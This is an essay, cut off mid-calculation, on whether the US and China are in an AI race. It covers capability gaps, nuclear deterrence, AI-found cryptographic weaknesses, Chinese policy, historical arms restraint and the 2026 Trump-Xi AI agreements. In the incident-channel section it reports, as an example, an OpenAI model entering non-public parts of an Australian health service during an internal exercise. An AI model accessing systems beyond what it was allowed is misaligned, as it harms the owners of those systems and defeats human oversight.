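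Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. In late 2025 it had estimated that models anyone can download were about three months behind the best models. In December 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese and still some months behind.

Researchers cannot tell from a steady lag in months which kind of growth is under way, because the follower stays exactly six months behind in every column of the table above. They would need to measure whether the same-day difference in capability grows over time. Comparisons of published models may also understate the American lead, since the leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released. Part of China's progress comes from distillation, which becomes harder if American companies keep their best models to themselves.

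Theft could end a lead in software almost immediately. In the example above, a follower that copied the leader's model after 2.9 years would go from having one-sixth of the leader's capability to matching it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports severe vulnerabilities in the security of advanced AI, based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and people who had run government hacking campaigns.

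The thief would still need chips to run the stolen model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. That advantage is harder to steal than a model, but China can reduce it by building more chips and data centres. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its advantages in chips, cloud computing and research.

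### From better AI to military power

*Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS in August 2026, divides the contest between the United States and China into phases that run from neither country having AGI to both having it. A decisive advantage would have to come from the period when only one of them has it. If China remained seven months behind, the United States would have seven months to do something that China could not undo once it had AGI too.

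A seven-month lead is short compared with the time it takes to produce weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions. The armed forces must then make thousands more decisions to put it into use, and people will disagree about many of them. If a new weapon took three years to field, China would have had AGI for more than two years by the time the first American units received it. China's own weapons would face similar delays, so the American lead would not disappear, but China would have time to see what was coming and prepare.

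Fearon thinks the greatest military benefit may therefore go to the country that uses AGI to make its defence industry much more efficient. Early adopters can still win wars against weaker opponents. He notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. OpenAI gives the older example of the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Its makers intended it for trade, but it also let European navies reach nations that had been safe from them.

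### Whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon's main argument is that AGI would not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which was usually necessary before they existed. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If a huge American advantage in wealth and conventional forces cannot overcome this threat, a further advantage from AGI might not either.

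To escape retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 targets would have only about a 13% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% per target, the chance would rise to about 82%, still leaving almost a one-in-five risk of retaliation. Fearon adds that nobody could test the whole operation in advance, so even an AGI could not confirm its estimates.

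The other side would also respond. Fearon lists several countermeasures:

- Decoys and random movements would make weapons harder to find.
- Submarines could hide in large inland lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.
- Physically separating nuclear control systems from other networks would make them harder to hack.
- If missile defences became very good, a state could use manoeuvring missiles or nuclear torpedoes, or smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance.

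Some of these measures would create new dangers. Smuggled bombs could cause an accidental war or fall into the hands of terrorists.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome such defences. Neither man can test his claims, but a serious chance that a few weapons will survive is enough to deter an attack, so an attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying them all. Fearon's argument is weakest if AI improves very fast, because new submarines take years to build and the defender might have to rely on what it already had. Even then, the defender could quickly disperse its launchers, deploy decoys or keep some bombers in the air.

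Fearon also objects to arguments based on the assumption that AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit. In his view, an AGI that could control the minds of enemy commanders would defeat every defence, but no government could safely trust its own leaders with it, so there is no sense in racing to acquire it.

His argument protects only states with nuclear weapons, and only their most vital interests. A country with much better AI might still seize disputed territory, defeat a state without nuclear weapons or win a limited war over Taiwan. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if its army is weaker.

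### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

Codebreaking is one way better AI could bring power without new factories. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

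The discoveries affect one part of Fearon's argument, his suggestion that a nuclear state could protect its orders by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. AI has now made some encryption less trustworthy, but it cannot break printed codes that are truly random, secret, as long as the message and never used twice. A message encrypted this way contains no information about the original, so nuclear commanders could still send short orders safely. Ordinary military and diplomatic messages are more exposed, and a state that has recorded them may be able to read them years later.

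A government that had made such a discovery alone and kept it secret could have gained a great intelligence advantage. But two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a close rival might soon have done so too, and safer standards already existed. Replacing the old cryptography still takes time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem before almost anyone else, plan to finish switching only in the first half of 2027. An attacker with a seven-month lead could do a great deal of spying before its victims replaced their cryptography.

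## Whether China is racing to AGI

A seven-month American lead is far less secure if the Chinese government is trying hard to catch up than if it mainly wants something else from AI. American officials usually assume that it is trying to catch up. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* opens with a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

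### What would count as racing

China obviously competes with the United States in AI, but a country can compete for customers, factories and scientific prestige without racing to AGI. Three signs would suggest that its government was doing so:

- *A stated goal of being first.* Leaders name AGI as a national aim and say that China must reach it before its rivals.
- *Concentrated resources.* The state directs a large share of the country's chips, money and researchers to AGI, at the expense of other uses of AI.
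- *Secrecy.* The state hides the work and restricts the movement of the people who do it.

The Manhattan Project had the second and third signs but no public goal, because the US government kept its aim secret. A covert Chinese project might look the same, so a lack of resources would be better evidence against a race than a lack of public declarations.

The US government would only partly pass this test itself. Trump talks constantly about winning, but he has started no crash programme for AGI and has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the US has not raced consistently either.

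### What the government says it wants

China stated its ambition to lead the world in AI most clearly in 2017, when the State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) and related industries worth ten times as much. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began with this plan. However, the plan measured success by research, industry and applications, and did not make AGI the end goal.

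The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 are about adoption. Officials want AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The fields they want to transform are science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. According to Transformer, the guidelines do not mention AGI or superintelligence, and their most urgent purposes are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population.

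China's Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The promise doesn't commit the government to a method, budget or date. It is still a change from the AI Plus guidelines of seven months earlier, and officials may have become more interested in AGI as AI improved.

Such references are harder to interpret in translation because the usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", a system with many uses. When the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to 通用人工智能 in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, it could have meant a machine that equals people at everything or models like ChatGPT. An analyst who translates every use of the term as "AGI" will find more official interest in AGI than one who reads each use in context.

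CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies Chinese-language sources, argues that the emphasis on adoption has misled some Americans. Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, had praised China for applying AI widely while American companies fixed their attention on AGI. CSET agrees that China is ahead in adoption but says that it "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". In this account, the state backs several possible routes:

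- large language models like DeepSeek's
- systems modelled on the brain
- hybrid systems that connect brains to computers
- "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world

Embodied AI could serve both aims. A factory robot is a practical product, and its developers can use the experience it collects to build more general AI. CSET says that Chinese scientists have begun to combine the two on the scale of a city. Several prominent researchers think AGI needs a body. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

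CSET's evidence rebuts the claim that the Chinese state has no interest in AGI. It is weaker evidence of a race, because a government can pay for AGI research for decades without believing that the first country to build it will dominate the rest. A patient sponsor might also spread its money over four routes. But if one of the less familiar routes succeeded, it might need fewer advanced chips than large language models, so American analysts who watched only data centres could miss it.

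Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke put more weight on what China's leaders believe. They wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of the government's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent. These advisers thought current methods were a promising step but probably not enough to reach AGI. The article appeared before the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, which may have changed some minds in Beijing, as they have elsewhere.

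### Xi in Washington

During his state visit to Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Sputnik's *白宮：中美兩國元首同意將相關新興技術稱為“超級智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026) reports that he also told Trump that their countries compete in AI but have more reason to cooperate, and that each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He proposed that the two governments jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account of the talks summarised in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

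These remarks were consistent with what the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had said in May, after Trump visited China. He called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that needed to improve AI governance together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Talk of cooperation is easy, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to want the leading country to be cautious. Xi could have said the same things while racing. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke can also point to actions, such as the launch in February 2025 of a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. But that body's supporters do not control how fast Chinese companies develop AI.

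The two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had accepted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The next day a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson neither adopted the name nor contradicted Trump, saying only that China "respects their choice of the term" and that the two sides could discuss it further as AI develops, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

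China's reluctance to use the name is no evidence either way about its plans for AGI, but the name could make later evidence easier to misread. If Chinese officials began to use it, an ordinary plan to put AI in hospitals would appear in English translation as a national campaign for super intelligence, which American readers could easily mistake for proof of a race.

### Money and computing power

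China's government spends heavily on the foundations of AI. In 2024 it set up the third phase of a national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan in financing over five years for companies throughout the AI supply chain, including robot makers.

A government would need chips whether it was racing to AGI or trying to put AI in every factory. American export controls give China a further reason to make its own chips, however it plans to use them. China's support for chipmaking therefore doesn't show whether it is racing to AGI or pursuing an ordinary industrial policy. Stronger evidence of a race would be officials concentrating chips, for example by taking them from competing companies and giving them to one laboratory. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise computing power, and Ó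 hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Manhattan-type project. China's national data-centre programme, which began in 2022, spreads computing over eight regional hubs with many customers.

A calculation with invented figures shows why this evidence is stronger than the wording of official plans. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% belief that China is secretly racing. A racing government would want to hide its aim, so the analyst gives it a 70% chance of publishing plans about adoption, against 95% for a government that is not racing. After reading such plans, the analyst should still see a

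(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.16, or 16%

chance of a race. A huge concentration of chips is harder to hide. If a racing government had only a 20% chance of concealing one, and a government that was not racing would show no such sign 95% of the time, a careful search that found nothing would reduce the original 20% to 5%.

Public plans are still worth reading, because Chinese officials use them to decide what to fund. Thousands of local governments compete to carry out national priorities, so when a national plan centres on adoption, they spend money on adoption. A secret AGI programme would have to compete for chips and engineers with the projects that follow the published plans.

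### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese companies do name AGI as their aim. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said so repeatedly. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba and Meta among established companies trying to build superintelligence. The head of Zhipu AI, another large-model developer, has expressed a similar ambition.

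Chinese AI companies spend much less than their American competitors. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Alibaba planned in early 2025 to spend more than $50 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years, or about $17 billion a year, and later said it would spend more. The investment firm Bridgewater expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest about $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

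Low spending does not prove low ambition, because DeepSeek became famous for building strong models cheaply and Chinese companies cannot buy as many advanced chips as they would like. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee on China in April 2026 that the country was "pursuing a different approach to AI", though he acknowledged that its companies talk about AGI. He has described Chinese developers as racing to make AI more efficient, get people to use it, and build it into machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts these aims with an American obsession with AGI.

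China's shortage of chips makes its motives hard to judge. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that AI adoption suits China's advantages, such as strong industry and plenty of specialised data. Betting everything on larger models would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, she said, because they have fewer chips and less capital. If she is right, a supporter of export controls could answer that China is not racing partly because the controls work. In that case, China might start racing once it can make enough chips of its own.

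A chief executive's statements to investors also do not establish the government's aims. Sam Altman's promises of AGI are not American policy, and Wu has the same commercial reasons to make such promises. But the Communist Party has more power over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones, and it could quickly make a company's models, engineers and data centres part of a state project. The companies' ambitions are therefore better evidence of how quickly China could enter a race than of whether it has entered one.

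### How much is secret

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that this meant they were working on a bomb. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, publish many of their methods and let anyone download their models.

A company that expected AGI to bring lasting dominance would have good reason to keep its best work to itself. But giving models away helps a company that is behind win users and attract outside developers, and the company could stop once it took the lead. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect the government to keep supporting open models, because China gains influence when foreign developers build on them.

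The best evidence of secrecy is a *Wall Street Journal* report from early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, and that American authorities might detain them to use in negotiations. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, at the United States' request in 2018. The travel restrictions show that Beijing considers AI researchers valuable to national security, but they are far milder than moving the researchers to a closed city, as the Soviet Union did with its bomb designers.

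Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They could have missed a well-hidden project, but such a project would need a large supply of chips that nobody had noticed were missing.

### Who spread the story of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He thinks it plausible that AI will one day let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely, but denies that China is visibly pursuing that goal.

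Ó hÉigeartaigh, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim followed the story's history in *When the Chips Are Down*, a study dated April 2026. They traced how technology companies and their allies used the idea of a race with China and compared it with the policies they wanted. Liu's article in Transformer, based largely on the study, describes three periods:

| Period | Who used the story | What they wanted |
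|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | Meta (then Facebook), Palantir, Scale AI | Less regulation, and more military spending on AI |
| Biden's presidency | Anthropic, researchers and foundations worried about AGI | Limits on China's access to advanced chips |
| Trump's second term | OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and technology investors | Fewer rules, faster construction and more exports |

Companies used the story of a race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted strict export controls to keep China from building powerful AI first, while Nvidia argued that the United States would win by selling its technology to the world. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

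According to the *New Yorker*, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could keep up. An official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Nine years later, there is no public evidence of such a project.

The study documents who repeated the story and what they stood to gain. It cannot show that officials would have thought differently without these people's influence, and some officials had reasons of their own, starting with China's 2017 plan. The story could also be true even if the people repeating it stood to gain. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder also paid for some of the research that promoted fears about AGI. The article therefore criticises its own funder, which makes a simple bias in the funder's favour less likely.

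Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, reached a similar view in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), arguing that an AI race would have no winners and many losers. Rendall and colleagues cite his warnings that the United States might not win and that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan, the source of many advanced chips, more likely to end in war. Triolo's clients may have a commercial interest in calmer relations with China, as defence companies do in worse ones.

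### How the answer changes the American argument

The public evidence suggests that China's government wants to lead the world in AI, prioritizes adoption and supports some AGI research, and that a few Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with limited resources. It does not fit a state-led race to build AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reached the same conclusion in 2025, although they noticed that political language was moving towards a race.

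This weakens the claim that China will certainly race ahead if American companies slow down. As Katzke and Futerman point out, a country cannot win a race that its rival has not entered. During the Second World War, American scientists built the atomic bomb largely because they feared a German one. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany had no serious programme, but the Manhattan Project continued.

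China could reach AGI without racing. If its companies kept their normal pace and stayed seven months behind the American ones, they would get there seven months later. They could get there first if American companies stopped for two years and Chinese ones kept going. How far they could get alone depends on how much of their progress comes from copying. A developer that relies on distillation needs a better model to copy, so an American slowdown would slow it too.

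Aschenbrenner's argument is harder to refute than simpler versions, because he forecast only that China would start racing once its leaders grasped the importance of AGI. Evidence about China's current priorities cannot disprove that forecast, but it does suggest that the United States has time to find out what China would accept in return for restraint.

China's next steps may also depend on what its leaders think the United States is doing. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made life very hard for people in China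 who were arguing for safety guardrails. If those people lose the argument and Beijing starts a crash programme, American supporters of a race will say they were right, and it will be difficult to prove that their policy caused the programme.

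## Whether development could be slowed, and whether talk of a race creates one

Past cases of successful restraint count against two claims about AGI. The first is that a country that holds back from a valuable technology only leaves it to a rival. The second is that governments could never agree to a halt or enforce one. If countries do race, it may be partly because people keep telling them that a race is under way.

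### Technologies that people held back from

In her December 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, Katja Grace, whose organisation AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, lists technologies that people have restricted, delayed or barely pursued. They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, new recreational drugs and much medical research. American regulators, for example, barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide, for about thirty years. Grace points out that countries often held back without any treaty, because of laws, ethical rules or public dislike.

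The list shows that people do not always develop a valuable technology at full speed. It is weaker evidence that a halt can last, because some of the technologies went ahead anyway. Fracking transformed the American energy industry, and nuclear power still produces about a tenth of the world's electricity. Grace also acknowledges that countries may have given up some weapons because they were not very useful.

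#### Editing human embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison. His work also led to the birth of a third child, and nobody has confirmed another case since. A 2020 survey of policies in 106 countries found 75 that prohibited pregnancies from gene-edited embryos and none that expressly permitted them.

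This restraint has held even though the method is cheap and thousands of laboratories and clinics could attempt it. The benefits are modest. Most parents who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, and a country that edited its citizens would wait decades for any advantage. Private investment may still weaken the restraint. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive, whose backers include Sam Altman, raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

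#### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned countries from developing or keeping biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspections.

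The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme, eventually employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Outsiders had struggled to prove a violation because a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory.

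The case supports half of the political claim, since a treaty without inspections failed to stop a determined government. But it counts against the competitive claim. The US government publicly voiced its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980 but did not restart its own weapons programme. It could tolerate Soviet cheating because biological weapons would not have given the Soviet Union a decisive advantage.

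#### Nuclear arms control

Nuclear weapons offered an enormous advantage, so countries limited them without giving them up. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit nuclear weapons partly because each could check the other's compliance. They could count missile silos and submarines in port from satellite images, and later treaties added inspections on the ground. But the first agreement to limit long-range missiles came in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima, when each side could already destroy the other. The agreements also depended on continued political support. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February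 2026.

| | Cost | Ease of detection | Expected benefit | Number of actors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo editing | Low | Hard before a birth | Modest and slow | Thousands of laboratories and clinics | One known experiment, three children |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Hard, because factories can look civilian | Doubtful for a nuclear power | Dozens of capable states | Most states complied, one cheated on a huge scale |
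| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Fairly easy for missiles and tests, harder for warheads | Very high | Few | Limits and reductions, no abolition |
| Frontier AI | Very high to develop, low to copy | Fairly easy for large data centres, hard for software | Very high | A few leading companies, mostly in two countries | Undecided |

### How AI compares

When countries have succeeded in limiting a technology, either it offered little advantage or rivals could monitor each other. Because many governments expect AI to bring great advantages, a lasting agreement would probably need inspections, as nuclear arms control did.

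The supply of advanced chips would help inspectors because it depends heavily on two companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips. Large data centres would also be hard to hide, since one with 100,000 of these chips might use about 140 megawatts of electricity, more than 100,000 American homes use.

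China's small share of the world's chips also weakens the claim that it would race ahead if American companies slowed down. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. That figure excludes the capacity they rent abroad. Hyams thinks Chinese companies would slow down too, because they rely on distillation. He used to run the job site Indeed and is on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

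Hyams suggests that Beijing might also accept limits for domestic reasons. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, argued that AI threatens Communist Party rule and called for tighter control. If the Chinese government shares that fear, it has a reason to restrain AI even if it distrusts Washington.

Restraint is harder because AI is software. A stolen model can be on another continent within hours, whereas a country that steals the design of a bomb must still produce the uranium or plutonium. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. Inspectors who could easily find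 a project using 100,000 chips might miss one using 1,600. A limit on computing power would therefore work best as a short-term measure, or if it also slowed research into more efficient training.

Profits are another obstacle. No company had a large business in anthrax or edited babies when governments restricted them, but technology companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. Investors, employees and customers would all lose from a halt, and many could lobby against it. They would lose less from a slowdown than from a halt, because companies could keep selling the models they already have.

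### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments most able to slow AI have begun to talk about its dangers. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

The main agreement came out of Xi's state visit in September. In a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), American officials announced two measures:

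- *A US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue.* The two governments will exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits. They planned the next exchange for November.
- *An incident channel.* Each government will have a direct way to contact the other about AI incidents.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both measures, though it called the technology AI. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

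Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the previous weekend. At those talks, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had also held their first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

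#### What they left undefined

The fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each government would have to tell the other. By mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

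EconoTimes describes a case that shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The US government might see no reason to tell China about an intrusion in Australia. But if the same model had entered a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials would want to know within hours that nobody had ordered an attack. The US government could tell them only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and reported it.

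Christopher LaRoche similarly argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

#### Trump's refusal and the November meeting

American officials soon set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. On 2 October, a week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal. This is hard to reconcile with a dialogue about risks. One explanation, based on Kratsios's remark, is that the administration would exchange warnings and information with China but would not let an agreement restrict American companies.

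In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that their dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi did meet in November, talking for about an hour on the 19th during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation. Trump later told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not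 discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The most specific result concerned the armed forces. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A rule that people must start major operations would allow an officer to launch a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets, but a rule covering every decision might not. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

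In their reported remarks after the meeting, neither Trump nor Bessent said that the incident channel was operating or that officials had held a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

These agreements show that the two countries can cooperate on some AI issues, but they barely test the political claim about a halt, because neither country has asked the other to limit development. Countries can agree to communicate long before they agree to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not limit their long-range missiles until nine years later. If AI begins to improve itself within a few years, a similar delay would be too long.

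### How talk of a race could start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the language of an AI race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the dangers of the language itself from those of a real race and those of somebody winning it. Even if nobody is racing, talk of a race can make careful debate look like a luxury and foreigners look like enemies. It can also persuade governments to start racing. The process has four steps:

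1. Politicians, companies or analysts say that a rival is racing to build a decisive technology.
2. Their government responds by cutting off the rival's supplies, relaxing safety rules or moving research into secrecy.
3. Officials in the rival country see these measures as hostile. Those who wanted to race gain influence, and the government speeds up its own work.
4. The first government treats this response as proof that the original claim was true.

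*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, by Anton Leicht, describes how the first two steps can happen without any action by a rival. Influential people predict that security agencies will take charge of AI, and others adjust their proposals to fit the government they expect. Campaigners present their causes as security measures, and money and research follow. The prediction comes true partly because so many people prepared for it.

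Leicht thinks several groups have reasons to make the prediction. Leading AI companies could gain government ties that newcomers would struggle to match, and defence contractors could win years of steady business. Safety campaigners may hope that Republicans who would not regulate a commercial product would regulate a strategic one. Some people may use security language just to convey that AI will be very important. Whether or not they want a race with China, all of them help to make competition with China the normal way to discuss AI.

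He adds that secrecy would make the prediction harder to correct. Once the government can say that only people with access to classified systems understand the danger, outside experts can no longer check whether the danger justified the secrecy.

The later steps are less complete, because China has no known crash programme for AGI. American talk of a race may have made one more likely without yet causing it.

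### Races built on mistakes

Governments have raced against rivals they misunderstood. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project. That fear was reasonable at first, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and Germany still had excellent physicists. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against a full-scale bomb programme. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to fear, he left the Manhattan Project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin greatly sped up the Soviet programme, so a project that began out of fear of Germany helped to start an arms race with the Soviet Union.

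The "missile gap" was an even clearer mistake. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four.

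The build-up continued after the discovery. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev now faced a real gap in America's favour, which was one of his reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union then built long-range missiles rapidly and had more than the United States by about 1970.

A simplified version of a model by the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson shows how one country's error can increase the effort of both. Suppose each country would spend 10 units a year on weapons for its own reasons, plus half of what it thinks its rival spends. If both judge correctly, each ends up spending 20. Now suppose the first country always overestimates its rival's spending by 20. If *x* is the first country's spending and *y* is the second's, then

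x = 10 + 0.5(y + 20) and y = 10 + 0.5x.

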